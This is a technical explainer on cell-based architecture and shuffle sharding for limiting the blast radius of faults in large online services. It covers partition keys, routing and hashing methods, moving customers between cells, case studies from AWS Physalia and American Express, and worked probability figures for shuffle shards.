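# Cell-based architecture and shuffle sharding: limiting how many customers one fault can harm

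## What cells and shards are, and which failures they contain

Cell-based architecture and shuffle sharding are two ways of arranging a large online service so that a single fault harms only some of its customers. In a cell-based architecture, the operator runs several complete, independent copies of the service, called cells, and assigns each customer to one of them. In shuffle sharding, the operator gives each customer its own small combination of servers from a common pool. Operators who use either method assume that faults will happen and try to reduce the blast radius, which is the share of customers or resources that one fault can harm. Much of the public writing on the subject comes from Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing division, which also calls the blast radius the "scope of impact".

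### An ordinary service, and the request that breaks it

AWS's *Workload isolation using shuffle-sharding*, an article by the engineer Colm MacCárthaigh, uses the example of a service that runs on eight identical servers. A load balancer passes each incoming request to whichever server is free, so any server may answer any customer. This arrangement handles a broken server well because the load balancer stops sending it requests and the other seven each take on about 14% more work. MacCárthaigh notes that such a service needs relatively little spare capacity.

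The design works badly when the request itself causes the failure. A request that triggers a bug and crashes the server handling it is called a poison request, or poison pill. It need not be malicious or even look unusual. In *Millions of Tiny Databases*, Brooker, Chen and Ping (2020) describe poison requests they encountered while building databases at AWS. These requests pass every check on arrival but fail when the software tries to carry them out, typically because nobody had specified how to handle a corner case such as division by zero.

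The caller gets no answer from the first server, so its program tries again. By now the load balancer has taken the crashed server out of rotation, so it sends the retry to a second server, which crashes in the same way. After six more retries, no server remains. Servers restart, so the outage lasts only if the retries crash them faster than they come back. A program that retries once a second will easily do that if each server takes a minute to start.

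Capping the number of requests each customer may send won't help here because eight requests would fall below any sensible cap, as MacCárthaigh points out in AWS's *Shuffle Sharding*. Adding servers doesn't help much either, since eighty retries are enough to take down eighty servers. The underlying reason, according to Brooker and colleagues, is that copies of the same software in the same state tend to hit the same bug at the same time, and redundancy adds no availability when failures are that closely correlated.

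A flood of ordinary requests can have a similar effect. *Addressing Cascading Failures*, a chapter of Google's book on running large services, defines a cascading failure as one that grows over time through positive feedback. When one server fails under load, its share moves to the others, which makes them more likely to fail too. In one example, a service is healthy at 10,000 requests a second and starts crashing at 11,000. Cutting traffic to 9,000 will almost certainly not stop the crashes, because by then few servers are up to share the load. If a tenth of them are healthy, traffic has to fall to about 1,000. Retries make this worse because each failed request is sent again. Microsoft's Exchange email service was out for almost 18 hours on 12 and 13 November 2026, and retries by customers' programs delayed the recovery, according to Infoblox's *Anatomy of a Cascading Failure* (2026).

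Poison requests are "not rare at all", the software engineer Tim Bray wrote in *On Sharding* (2019). A customer's settings can cause a similar failure, as happened at Fastly, a company whose servers deliver web pages on behalf of other sites. On 12 May 2021, Fastly began installing software with a bug that only a specific customer configuration could trigger. On 8 June, one customer made a valid settings change that triggered it, and 85% of Fastly's global network began returning errors. Fastly's monitoring detected the disruption within a minute, but its engineers needed forty minutes to find the configuration responsible, according to the timeline that the Fastly executive Nick Rockwell published in *Summary of June 8 outage*.

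### Fixed pairs, cells and shuffled pairs

Simple sharding divides the eight servers into four fixed pairs, called shards, and assigns each customer to one shard instead of letting every server answer every customer. If a customer sends a poison request, it crashes one server in the shard, and the retry crashes the other. The damage stops there because the load balancer can't send that customer's requests to any other server. The blast radius falls from 100% of customers to the 25% who share that shard.

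Cells extend the same division to the whole service. Four pairs of servers that all use one database can still go down together if a request corrupts the database or locks it up, so each cell has its own copy of everything it needs. *Reducing the Scope of Impact with Cell-Based Architecture* (2024), AWS's main public guide to the method, gives the example of an application with a load balancer, some servers and a database. Opening a second cell means installing a second set of all three. Ideally, cells share no state and don't call one another. A thin shared layer in front of them, the cell router, reads a partition key from each request (usually something like a customer number) and forwards the request to the right cell. If ten cells share the traffic equally, the failure of one leaves 90% of requests unaffected.

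In shuffle sharding the pairs overlap. One customer gets servers 1 and 4, another gets servers 1 and 8, and so on through the 28 possible pairs. If the first customer sends a poison request, servers 1 and 4 both crash. The second customer loses server 1, but its program retries and gets an answer from server 8. Only customers with exactly the same pair (shuffle shard) lose service altogether. A quarter of the servers crash, as with fixed pairs, but far fewer than a quarter of customers lose service. This works only if customers' programs retry, although retries also spread the poison request.

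An operator can combine the two methods by shuffling customers among the servers inside one cell. Shuffling them across cells would mean that cells share customers, which AWS rules out by definition. In this report, "worker" means any unit that does the work in such an arrangement, whether a server, a queue or a database.

The data plane is the part of a system that does its everyday work, and the control plane changes the system's configuration. In the eight-server service, answering a customer's request is data-plane work, while adding a ninth server or moving a customer to another pair is control-plane work. AWS's *Control planes and data planes* classes launching a rented server as a control-plane action and the running server itself as part of the data plane. A launch involves finding a machine with room, attaching a network and a disk, issuing credentials and more. Control planes are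 therefore more complicated than data planes, and statistically more likely to fail. This matters for a cell-based service because the control plane creates cells and moves customers between them.

Begg and Kang (2025), in *Transforming monoliths with cell-based architecture*, define blast radius as the maximum impact that a failure or a faulty change might have. Because this is a maximum, a service with ten cells has a blast radius of 50% if one cell holds half the customers, however small the other nine are.

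### Where the idea comes from

AWS compares this design to a ship's hull, which is divided by upright walls called bulkheads into watertight compartments so that a breach floods only one. The comparison explains well how damage is contained, but it explains less well who is harmed. A ship with one flooded compartment can still carry all its passengers to port, whereas a service with one failed cell stops working completely for that cell's customers, while most customers are unaffected.

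The practice grew out of outages. When AWS started in 2006, Brooker and colleagues recall, it measured availability as the percentage of time a system was up. In 2008 it introduced availability zones, units of capacity that correspond to separate data centres, so that customers could plan for the loss of one. On 21 April 2011, a botched network change made 13% of the disk volumes in a single zone unavailable. The affected volumes kept sending requests to a control plane shared by the whole region. The requests failed and were retried, and the overload degraded the control plane for customers across the region. That failure inspired Physalia, a database divided into a very large number of small cells, which AWS began designing in 2013. By September 2023, when AWS first published its guide for outside engineers, its own teams had been using cells for more than a decade.

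### Faults that stop at the wall

According to AWS, dividing the work contains failed deployments, poison requests, misbehaving clients, corrupted data and operators' mistakes. It does not contain them all for the same reason, and anyone evaluating a real system should consider the reasons separately.

Cells contain poison requests and floods from one customer without anyone having to step in. The router sends that customer's requests to only one cell, however often the customer's program retries. Corrupted data likewise stays in the database of the cell where the corruption began. The Fastly case shows why this automatic protection is useful. The bug had been in the software for nearly four weeks before anyone triggered it, so a cautious release would probably not have revealed it. In a service with ten cells, each loading only its own customers' settings, all ten would have had the bug,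 but the setting that triggered it would have reached only one.

Every cell eventually runs the same software, so cells contain a bad change only if the operator installs the new version in one cell first and watches what happens before updating the others. AWS's *REL10-BP03 Use bulkhead architectures* lists updating all cells at the same time as a common mistake.

Cells can also limit the harm from an operator's error. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon S3 Service Disruption* describes one such error in S3, Amazon's file-storage service. On 28 February 2017, a member of the S3 team followed an established procedure to remove a few servers from a subsystem used in billing, but one of the inputs was wrong and the command removed more servers than intended. Cells limit an error like this when a command can act on only one cell at a time. If the operator's tools reach all the cells at once, the error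 can do as much harm as it would without cells.

These human and software causes account for much of the downtime in practice. In the experience of Brooker and colleagues, operations such as releasing code, changing configuration and applying security patches are dominant contributors. The major incidents of 2026 fit this pattern only partly. *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026* (Haranas, 2026) attributes them mainly to software bugs, hardware limitations and cooling problems, rather than cyberattacks. Cells can help with software bugs but do not prevent cooling failures.

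### Faults that cells were not designed for

AWS says it did not intend cells to remedy failed dependencies or single points of failure. A dependency is anything outside the cell that the cell needs in order to work. If a system's ten cells all check passwords with the same login service and that service stops, none of them can accept logins. A single point of failure is a component with no substitute, such as a cell's only database, whose failure takes down the whole cell.

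Cells are therefore not failover domains either, where failover means moving work from a failed unit to a healthy one. Suppose twelve cells are spread evenly over three availability zones, with each cell entirely in one zone. If a zone loses power, four cells fail and a third of the customers lose service. The first option AWS gives is to accept this, because the damage stayed within its intended limit. An operator who finds a third too much can keep standby copies of each cell in another zone, at considerable extra cost, or build each cell across several zones. Begg and Kang make the same distinction, using zones for redundancy and cells for compartments.

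Moving customers from a failed cell to working ones might be fine after a power cut, if those cells have room, but after a poison request it would spread the fault, because the customer who broke the first cell would break the second too. An automatic system often can't tell the two situations apart in time. Strict confinement keeps customers in their assigned cell to stop faults from spreading this way, even though moving them would sometimes have worked.

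### Five percent of requests, or five percent of customers

AWS asks anyone considering cells whether it is better for every customer to see 5% of their requests fail or for 5% of customers to see all their requests fail. It doesn't give an answer. If customers send similar amounts of traffic, about the same number of requests fail either way, so the answer depends on how the failures affect the customers who see them.

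Spreading the failures across customers is better when they happen at random and the requests are safe to repeat. With a 5% failure rate, one retry cuts the chance of failure to 1 in 400, and a second cuts it to 1 in 8,000, which most people would never notice. Spreading is also better when no single customer can tolerate a total outage. An emergency dispatch centre, for example, can keep working if it has to repeat one request in twenty, but not if every request fails.

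Concentrating the failures on a few customers is better when a task depends on many requests all succeeding. If a task takes twenty requests and each fails independently 5% of the time, with no retries, about 64% of tasks fail, and the service is nearly useless for everyone. Concentrating them is also better when half-finished work is hard to correct, as with payments. The operator then has a known list of affected customers to check and compensate, and a small set of machines to repair, while the other 95% of customers have nothing to clean up.

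The assumption that the totals are equal often doesn't hold, though. If an ordinary service with spare capacity loses 5% of its servers, no customers are affected, whereas if a whole cell fails, all of its customers lose service. Cells do better with a poison request, which would keep taking down an ordinary service's servers until all requests failed for everyone, but harms only the 5% of customers in one cell.

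AWS also argues that cells reduce the total amount of failure, because an operator can test a small cell to its limits and repair it faster. Physalia provides some evidence for this. Brooker and colleagues found that storage servers reached their configuration database on the first try clearly more often after Physalia replaced an older system in one data centre. But Physalia also placed its data closer to the machines that needed it, so the division into cells can explain only part of the improvement.

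## Dividing a service into cells and routing customers to them

### Choosing the partition key

An operator dividing a service into cells starts with the partition key, the value in each request that determines which cell handles it. Suppose the service stores invoices for 1.1 million small businesses and will have ten cells. If the key is the business's account number, all of a business's data sits in one cell, and almost anything its staff do, such as issuing an invoice or listing the unpaid ones, needs only that cell. If the key is the invoice number, a business's invoices are spread across all ten cells, and listing the unpaid ones requires querying every cell. If each cell is up 99.9% of the time and they fail independently, all ten are up together only 99.0% of the time, so dividing the service has made that request less reliable.

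AWS advises matching the key to the "grain of the service", meaning the way of dividing its work that needs the fewest interactions between cells. Some requests will involve more than one cell whichever key is chosen. In the invoicing service, one business may send an invoice to another whose records are in a different cell. AWS accepts this for a small minority of requests, and suggests that the first cell go back through the cell router instead of calling the other cell directly.

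According to AWS, every request must also contain the key or something from which the router can always work it out. This is difficult because people log in with an e-mail address and programs often present only an access token, which is a kind of password for software. GitLab, a company that hosts software projects, has had to solve both problems. GitLab's *HTTP Router* describes tokens that contain the number of the organization, group or project they belong to, so that the router can decode the token and pick the cell. GitLab's *Cells* describes a central Topology Service where each cell has to claim a username or e-mail address. No two cells can claim the same one, so each name or address leads to exactly one cell, but the drawback is that all the cells share this service.

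Some customers outgrow their cell. AWS gives the example of a single customer who exceeds the 10,000 transactions a second that a cell can handle. If the customer number is the whole key, the operator cannot divide that customer's work. AWS suggests adding a second part to the key that suits the business. In the invoicing service this might be the country, so that a retailer's French and German invoices can go to different cells. To answer a request about both countries, the service then has to query two cells and merge the results, which engineers call scatter-gather. The split also widens the blast radius, since a bug that only this retailer triggers can now bring down two cells.

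A large customer that still fits in one cell is easier to handle, because the operator can give it its own cell. AWS says a surprising number of customers will pay for that.

### One zone or several

A cell's machines can all be in one availability zone or spread over several. AWS considers several zones better unless customers buy the service zone by zone, as they do with rented servers. A cell that spans zones keeps running when one fails, and many of AWS's ready-made databases and queues already work across zones, so the operator has less to build.

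Operators have less control over a cell that spans zones during what AWS calls gray failures, where some components become unstable without failing outright. Moving work out of one zone may not fix the problem. With single-zone cells, operators can accurately identify which zone is in trouble and act on it, but they need a router in each zone, and clients have to choose the right one. AWS also warns that copying state to a standby cell in another zone can undermine the cells' independence.

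Cost can also favour single-zone cells. AWS's *Guidance for a Cell-Based Architecture for Amazon EKS* recommends them for services made up of many small programs that communicate constantly, because traffic within a zone avoids the charge for crossing between zones. However, this design protects less against poison requests than the word "cell" suggests. It spreads clients over the cells by weight rather than by customer, so one customer's retries can reach several cells. It also allows cells to keep data in databases that span zones, and if cells share such a database, a fault in it can affect all of them.

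### Mapping keys to cells

The router needs a rule that maps each key to a cell. Rules differ in how much state the router must hold, how evenly they spread customers, and how many customers must change cells when the operator adds one. For most services the number of moves matters most, because each move requires transferring a customer's data while the customer is using it.

The most flexible rule is a full table with a row for every customer. The operator can assign any customer to any cell, and can open an eleventh cell without moving existing customers by sending only new ones to it. But the invoicing service's table has 1.1 million rows, and the service depends on it constantly. No business can sign up unless the control plane can write to the table, and the router needs the new row immediately so that the business can start using the service.

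Key ranges need far less state. Accounts 1 to 110,000 go to the first cell, the next 110,000 to the second, and so on, so the router holds only ten boundaries. But neighbouring accounts may resemble each other, and if the newest customers are the busiest, the last cell will be the busiest too. To open an eleventh cell, the operator can cut one cell's range in half, which moves only 55,000 businesses but leaves nine cells twice as full as the other two. Making all eleven ranges equal means shifting the boundaries, which moves 300,000 businesses if the new range goes in the middle and 550,000 if it goes at the end.

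Hashing avoids the problem of similar neighbours. A hash function turns a key into a number that looks random but is always the same for that key. In modulo hashing, the router divides this number by the number of cells and uses the remainder to pick the cell. With ten cells averaging 110,000 businesses each, a typical cell is within about 0.3% of that average. The router needs to store only the number of cells.

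Adding an eleventh cell forces most businesses to move. A business stays in its cell only if its number leaves the same remainder when divided by 10 and by 11. This is true of ten in every 110 consecutive numbers, those that leave a remainder of 0 to 9 when divided by 110. So one business in eleven stays, and the other million have to move, even though the new cell needs only 100,000 businesses to hold its fair share.

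Consistent hashing is a family of methods that move roughly that minimum. The simplest to state is jump hashing. *A Fast, Minimal Memory, Consistent Hash Algorithm* (Lamping and Veach, 2014) presents it in about five lines of code. The calculation runs as if the cells had opened one at a time. Every key starts in the first cell. When the second cell opens, each key jumps to it with probability 1/2. When the third opens, each key jumps to it with probability 1/3, and so on. The random numbers are generated from the key, so every router gets the same answer for the same customer. When the eleventh cell opens, each business jumps to it with probability 1/11 and otherwise stays put. About 100,000 businesses move to the new cell, about 10,000 from each of the ten old cells.

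The older and better-known method is the ring. The operator places each cell at random points on a circle, and the router hashes the customer's key to a point on the same circle and picks the next cell clockwise. A new cell takes over only the stretches just before its own points. With few points per cell, the shares are very uneven. Lamping and Veach calculated that with ten points per cell, about 1% of cells will have less than 0.37 times or more than 1.98 times the average share, and that even with 1,000 points, about 1% will differ from the average by at least 8%.

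Appleton and O'Reilly (2015), in *Multi-probe consistent hashing*, simulated a ring of ten servers. With two points per server, the busiest server had 2.23 times the average load in the median trial. Reducing that to 1.04 took 1,611 points per server. They got the same evenness with one point per server by hashing each customer's key 21 times and choosing the server closest to any of the hashes.

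Much of this research aims to save memory and nanoseconds, which few cell-based services need to do. The ring with 1,611 points took about 35,000 bytes per server, or 350 kilobytes for ten servers, which any router can hold. The savings matter at the scale of *Local Rendezvous Hashing* (Guan, 2025), which tested 5,000 servers with 256 points each and found that the busiest carried 28% more load than average.

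The main limitation of jump hashing, which Guan's results also show, is that it identifies cells only by consecutive numbers, so an operator can cleanly close only the last one. When Guan removed 1, 10 or 50 servers at a time and renumbered the rest, an average of 66% of keys moved, when about 0.4% needed to. Guan points out that jump hashing was never meant for this. Lamping and Veach designed it for stored data, where a shard can't simply disappear because it holds the only copy. The same is true of most cells, but operators do sometimes want to retire one other than the last.

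AWS describes a two-step method that avoids most of these difficulties. The operator creates a large, fixed number of logical buckets, say 22,000. The router finds a customer's bucket by modulo hashing, then looks up the bucket's cell in a table. Because the number of buckets never changes, adding a cell doesn't force most customers to move. Each bucket holds about 50 businesses, and each of the ten cells starts with 2,200 buckets. To open an eleventh cell, the operator reassigns 200 buckets from each old one. The table has 22,000 rows instead of 1.1 million, and the operator still decides which buckets move and when.

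| Method | State the router holds | Spread of customers | Businesses that move when an eleventh cell opens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full table | 1.1 million rows | Whatever the operator chooses | None, or 100,000 to even out the cells |
| Key ranges | Ten boundaries | Depends on the keys | 55,000 to split one cell; 300,000 to 550,000 to even out all of them |
| Modulo hashing | The number of cells | Nearly even | 1,000,000 |
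| Jump hashing | The number of cells | Nearly even | About 100,000 |
| Ring, 1,000 points per cell | 10,000 points | Mostly within 8 or 9% | About 100,000 |
| Buckets with a table | 22,000 rows | Nearly even, and adjustable | About 100,000 |

For a service with tens of cells and data to move, buckets are probably the best default, but a full table is better if customers are few or differ greatly in size. Hashing evens out the number of customers per cell but not their traffic, so a cell with exactly 110,000 businesses can still be overloaded if one of them is a supermarket chain.

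### The override table

AWS therefore advises adding an override table to every method except the full table, which doesn't need one. An override table is a short list of keys and the cell that must handle each one, and it takes precedence over the general rule. An engineer can use it to send a test account to a new cell before any real customer arrives, or to place the supermarket chain in a cell with room for it.

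The other main use is quarantine. If one account keeps crashing the servers in cell 7, an entry that sends the account to an empty spare cell lets cell 7 recover. The entry redirects the account's requests immediately, but it doesn't move the data. Unless someone has copied the data to the spare cell, that cell can't answer the requests, and the quarantined business is offline. The roughly 110,000 other businesses in cell 7 are still much better off.

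Operators need to keep overrides up to date because an override stays in force when the general rule changes. A forgotten one can keep sending a customer to a cell that is about to close.

### How large a cell should be

A cell has to be big enough for its largest customer and small enough for engineers to test at full load. AWS recommends loading a test cell until it breaks, then setting the maximum size safely below that point. Regularly simulating the traffic of all 1.1 million businesses would cost most companies too much, but simulating one cell at its maximum size is reasonable.

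The two requirements can conflict. Suppose the invoicing service receives 60,000 requests a second at its busiest, the largest customer sends 4,000 of them, and a test cell breaks at 10,000. If the operator caps each cell at 6,000, ten cells are enough, and each carries a tenth of the traffic. Halving the blast radius to 5% requires twenty cells of 3,000 requests a second, which are too small for the largest customer. The operator can split that customer with a longer partition key, or build one oversized cell for it and test that cell separately.

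A cell can run out of storage while its servers are nearly idle, so the operator needs to set separate limits for requests per second, storage, the number of customers and any other resource that could run out. The cell also has to enforce these limits. A common way to limit requests is a token bucket, which gives each customer an allowance of requests that refills at a steady rate. When the allowance runs out, the system refuses further requests from that customer until it refills.

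Beyond these constraints, AWS lists advantages of both small and large cells. Small cells are less likely to hit AWS's per-account limits or unknown software limits that appear only at scale. Large cells use hardware more efficiently and leave fewer copies to maintain. AWS doesn't recommend a number, but it says no service needs extremely large cells.

### The cell router

All the cells share the router, so a bug in it can cut off every customer. AWS addresses this by keeping everything except routing out of the router. Rules about prices, permissions or special customers belong inside the cells, where a mistake affects fewer customers. A simple router is also easier to test thoroughly.

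One design needs almost no router. The operator gives each customer its own web address and uses the domain name system (DNS), the internet's directory of addresses, to point that address at the customer's cell. A second design uses a program that looks up the customer in a database on every request. Its information is always current, but the whole service stops if the database does. In a third design, the control plane writes the whole map of customers to cells to a file, and each router loads the file into memory and watches for changes.

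Holding the map in memory gives the router static stability, which means it can keep working from existing state when something it depends on fails. If the control plane or the file store goes down, each router continues with the last map it loaded. New businesses can't sign up and existing ones can't change cells, but no one else is affected. This doesn't protect against a wrong map, which every router will load just as it would a correct one.

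GitLab's design combines lookups with caching. Its Topology Service stores the full table, and the routers query it to find which cell holds a given project or user. GitLab's targets for the service are a 20-millisecond response time and 99.95% reliability, which allows one lookup in 2,000 to fail. That would be a high failure rate if every page view needed a lookup. The routers therefore cache the results and use each one for many similar requests, according to GitLab. They have no built-in concept of an organization and follow configurable rules to find the key.

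AWS adds that a router must keep the traffic for different cells apart. Otherwise, if cell 3 hangs, requests for it can pile up and use all the router's connections, so that customers of the nine healthy cells can't get through either.

### Moving a customer to another cell

Sooner or later, a customer will have to change cells, because it has grown too big or because the operator has opened a new cell. AWS recommends building the tools for this from the first day, and outlines a move in four steps:

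1. Clone the customer's data into the new cell, as a copy without authority.
2. Make the new copy the authoritative one.
3. Redirect requests from the old location to the new.
4. Delete the data from the old cell.

Copying a customer's data takes time, and the customer keeps working meanwhile. If the customer issues an invoice after the program has copied that part of the database, the invoice exists only in the old cell unless the operator also sends later changes across. Copying also adds load to the old cell, which may be the one the operator was trying to relieve. Lamping and Veach observe that an overloaded shard may not be able to handle transferring its data.

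If both cells number their invoices from 1, records moved to another cell will also clash with those already there. GitLab avoids this by giving each new cell its own block of at least 100 billion numbers.

The second step risks leaving both cells, or neither, with authority. If the old cell keeps accepting changes after the new one has started, the two copies will differ, and someone will later have to work out which of two invoices with the same number is real. Stopping the old cell first prevents this but leaves a short gap in which the customer can't save anything. For most services the gap is the better choice, since the customer can try again a few seconds later.

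Redirection is rarely instantaneous because routers that hold the map in memory update at different times. In a reference design from AWS, the old cell therefore keeps a marker that redirects the customer's program to the new cell. Any customer who still reaches the service through that marker depends on both cells and loses service if either fails. Alternatively, the control plane can finish moving the data before the router sends any traffic to the new cell. This avoids most of the dependency between cells but requires closer coordination.

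The last step of a move, deleting the old copy, is the hardest to undo. Brooker and colleagues report that early in the rollout of Physalia, AWS's database of very small cells, a bug in the deployment tools put an old version of the software back on a few machines. That version ignored a condition it could not interpret, and the resulting corruption made some cells look empty to the control plane, which deleted them. The engineers fixed the problem quickly, with little effect on customers. They then limited how fast the control plane can act and added a "big red button" that lets operators stop it. The incident did not involve moving a customer, but a program that cleans up after moves could also delete data that is still needed. It should delete slowly, and only after confirming that the new copy is complete and that requests have stopped arriving at the old one.

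### American Express: restarting a payment in another cell

American Express' *Cell-Based Architecture for Resilient Payment Systems* (2026) describes a platform that processes live card payments. Each cell has its own programs, databases and DNS, and no cell spans more than one region. A payment never has to wait for an answer from another cell.

To make that possible, the company copies slowly changing data, such as currency rates and merchant category codes, into every cell before any payment needs it. Other data changes with every transaction, and copying might not keep up. For payments that depend on such data, the router uses the partner, the market or the type of payment to pick the cell that already has the current version. The partition key therefore varies with the kind of payment and need not be the cardholder.

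The router, a program called the Global Transaction Router, holds long-lived connections to the banks on both sides of a payment and interprets only as much of each message as it needs to choose a cell, according to American Express' *Migrating the Payments Network Twice with Zero Downtime* (2026). It keeps its configuration in memory and continues using the last version if the configuration service fails. If the logging system can't keep up, the router discards log entries rather than delay payments.

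American Express makes an exception to strict confinement when a cell fails in the middle of a payment. The platform restarts the original transaction from the beginning in a healthy cell, but only if the payment has not yet left the platform for an outside party such as the card's issuer. For card authorizations, the company has put that step near the end of processing, so most failures happen while a restart is still safe. Other kinds of payment carry a unique number that stays the same through every retry, and systems further along use it to discard duplicates.

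These rules prevent double charges, but a poison request can still spread to another cell with each restart, so a design like this also needs to limit how often it restarts the same payment. American Express has presumably judged that losing payments whenever a cell fails would be worse than this risk.

The company's best published evidence concerns the router. The company used it to move live card traffic from its old platform to the new one, starting with 1%, then 5% and 10%, and later used similar controls to move the platform to new infrastructure. It reports that neither move interrupted a transaction. This is good evidence that operators can shift traffic between systems gradually and reverse the shift quickly, but weaker evidence of how well the cells contain a software fault.

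### Physalia: a cell for every disk

AWS rents out virtual disks, called volumes, and keeps each one on two storage servers. Physalia has the narrower job of recording which server has the main copy. It has little to do on a normal day, but when a network or power failure separates many servers at once, many volumes need this information immediately and can't be read or written until they get it.

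No operation involves more than one volume, so the partition key was easy to choose. Brooker and colleagues gave each volume its own key and each key its own cell, and Physalia's interface limits each request to one key.

A Physalia cell consists of seven copies of a very small database on seven machines, called nodes. A change must be accepted by a majority of the nodes, so a cell works as long as four of them can reach one another. The engineers chose seven as a compromise, because a larger cell is less likely to fail when few nodes are down but more likely to fail when most are. If each node is down 10% of the time, independently of the others, a cell of three loses its majority 2.8% of the time and a cell of seven only 0.27%. In a disaster that takes out 60% of all nodes at random, a cell of three has a 65% chance of failing and a cell of seven has a 71% chance. With seven copies, every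 change is also on at least four disks, which Brooker and colleagues estimate makes the data about 5,000 times more durable than the two copies of the volume itself.

Physalia keeps copies close to the customer, whereas operators normally spread them as widely as they can. In the simplified data centre that Brooker and colleagues use as an example, all seven nodes are in the same row of racks as the customer's server and the two storage servers. If the whole row loses power, the customer's server is down too, so nobody needs an answer from the nodes. Within the row, the nodes occupy at least three racks and three separate power supplies, with no majority on any one supply. A split of three, two and two satisfies this, since losing any one supply leaves at least four nodes.

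When a customer attaches a volume to a different server, the control plane moves the volume's cell closer to that server by replacing distant nodes with nearer ones, one at a time. This typically finishes within a minute because each cell holds so little data. Physalia has no central router, so customers' programs look up their cell in a widely copied directory. If the directory is unreachable, they can keep using an old answer indefinitely. Nodes that a cell has left keep a pointer to its new location for a long time. An outdated entry may delay a request, but it can't lead to a wrong answer, because at most three of the seven old nodes can lack a record of their replacement, which is too few for a majority. The engineers used a formal specification language, TLA+, to check that this still holds when a cell moves several times in quick succession.

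By 2020 Physalia was running in more than 60 availability zones. In one typical large installation, 99% of reads took less than 10 milliseconds, and writes typically took less than 50. In simulations of network failures, even a crude version of the placement rule made a volume up to four times less likely to lose access to its configuration than if a database in a single location had stored it. Brooker and colleagues ran these simulations on a simplified, outdated model of a data centre, so the factor of four is only a rough guide. The improvement they measured in production is stronger evidence, although it compares Physalia with an older system that also had temporary overloads.

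Physalia's cells share machines, so they don't meet the definition in AWS's later guide. Each node belongs to many cells, and the control plane tries to give every node a different mix of cells. If a poison request crashes all seven nodes of one cell, that cell is lost. Another cell that shares one or two of those nodes still has at least five of its seven and continues to work.

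## Giving each customer its own combination of servers

Shuffle sharding lets customers share some workers, much as Physalia's cells share nodes. The control plane picks k of the n workers for each new customer. The customer's program sends requests only to those k, and if one doesn't answer, it tries another of them.

To keep requests on the right k workers, AWS suggests giving each customer its own web address, which DNS translates into those workers' addresses. *Shuffle sharded load balancing* (Golden, 2020), a patent granted to Amazon, describes a load balancer that routes the requests instead. It reads the customer's number from each request, works out the shard, and forwards the request to one of the shard's healthy workers, for example the one with the fewest open connections. If that worker fails, the load balancer tries another in the same shard, so the customer's program doesn't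 have to handle shards. If all k workers are down, the load balancer must not send requests to the rest of the pool, because that would spread a poison request to everyone.

The number of retries limits the shard size, k. A customer who shares three of four workers with the sender of a poison request may need three retries to reach the one that still works. AWS calls three retries a common setting, which allows shards of four workers.

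An operator can also assign shards more narrowly than by customer, for example by customer and type of operation. Then, if a business using the invoicing service crashes servers whenever it requests an annual report, it could still issue invoices, provided that its shards for the two operations differ.

### Counting the combinations

The number of possible shuffle shards is the number of ways to choose k workers out of n, ignoring order. This number, C(n,k), equals n! / (k! (n−k)!). For two of eight workers, there are 8 × 7 = 56 ordered draws, but each pair comes up twice, so there are 28 shards, as in the earlier example.

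To find the blast radius, suppose that one customer's poison request has crashed all k of its workers. Another customer's shard, chosen independently at random, may contain j of the crashed workers, where j is anything from zero to k. There are C(k,j) ways to choose those j, and C(n−k,k−j) ways to choose the rest of the shard from the workers still running. The probability of sharing exactly j workers is therefore:

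P(j) = C(k,j) × C(n−k,k−j) / C(n,k)

For eight workers and shards of two, the formula gives:

- no shared workers: 1 × 15 / 28, or 53.6%
- one shared worker: 2 × 6 / 28, or 42.9%
- both workers shared: 1 × 1 / 28, or 3.6%

So 3.6% of the other customers lose service, compared with 25% when the operator divides the workers into four fixed pairs. But in both designs, 25% of the other customers' first attempts reach a crashed worker. With shuffle sharding, 21.4% come from customers who share one worker with the bad customer, since half of their first attempts go to that worker, and 3.6% come from customers who share both. Shuffle sharding spreads these failed attempts over customers who mostly have another worker to try. If their programs don't retry, it is arguably worse than fixed pairs, because 46% of customers see errors instead of 25%.

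Shuffle sharding also requires spare capacity for retries. When two of the eight workers crash, the other six take over the traffic of customers who were assigned only one of the two. With fixed pairs, the load on the surviving workers doesn't change. The table shows how the extra load grows with k, assuming that customers are equally busy and spread evenly over all possible shards.

| Workers per customer | Possible shards | Customers who lose service | Workers that crash | Extra load on each survivor |
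|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 12.5% | 12.5% | None |
| 2 | 28 | 3.6% | 25% | 29% |
| 3 | 56 | 1.8% | 37.5% | 57% |
| 4 | 70 | 1.4% | 50% | 97% |

In a pool of eight workers, giving each customer four workers instead of two cuts the blast radius from 3.6% to 1.4%. But when a shard of four fails, the remaining workers need almost twice their normal capacity. Without it, they may fail from overload, and all the other customers would lose service too. Shards of two are probably the better choice for a pool of this size.

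In a larger pool, this conflict nearly disappears. With 100 workers and five per customer, there are 75,287,520 possible shards. A poison request crashes 5% of the workers, and the rest take on about 5% more load. Of the other customers, 77.0% share no worker with the customer that sent the request, 21.1% share one, 1.8% share two and about 0.06% share three or more. The chance that a given customer shares all five is 1 in 75 million.

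If the shard size k stays fixed, the number of possible shards grows as a power of the number of workers n, although AWS describes the numbers as getting exponentially better as workers and customers are added. Doubling a large pool multiplies the number of possible shards by about 2^k, which is four for pairs and 32 for shards of five. With fixed shards, doubling the pool only doubles the number of shards.

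All these figures are for one harmful customer at a time, and the blast radius grows if several misbehave at once.

### Correcting the figures of 56 and 1,680

The early AWS blog post that introduced the method to outside engineers gives different numbers. For eight workers, it gives 56 possible shards of two, and an impact of 1/1680 of customers with shards of four. These figures come from counting ordered draws (8 × 7 and 8 × 7 × 6 × 5), which counts every pair twice and every set of four 24 times. Counting each combination once gives 28 shards of two and 70 shards of four, so the impact with shards of four is 1/70 of customers.

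The mistake makes shuffle sharding look safer than it is. In a service with 10,000 customers and shards of four servers, about 143 customers lose service, not the six or so that the post's figure implies.

MacCárthaigh, who wrote the post, had made the same mistake in its opening example, which compares shards to hands of cards. An earlier version gave 7 million possible four-card hands. A note at the end corrects this to 300,000, but the server figures remain uncorrected. MacCárthaigh's later article for AWS has the correct 28, but *AWS Route 53 Shuffle Sharding Uses Randomness To Reduce Failure Impact* (Bhayani, 2026) repeated 56 in August 2026. Anyone checking the figure may be misled because 56 is the correct number of three-server shards.

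### Assigning shards by hashing

Infima, an open-source library from AWS, includes two ways of assigning shards. The simpler one is stateless, so it computes a customer's shard from the customer's number whenever a request needs it, rather than storing the assignment.

In the version Golden describes, the load balancer uses the customer's number to seed a pseudo-random number generator, which always produces the same sequence from the same seed. It uses that sequence to shuffle the list of workers, then takes the first k as the customer's shard. Every load balancer with the same list therefore gets the same shard for the same customer without looking anything up. Customers' own programs can do the calculation too.

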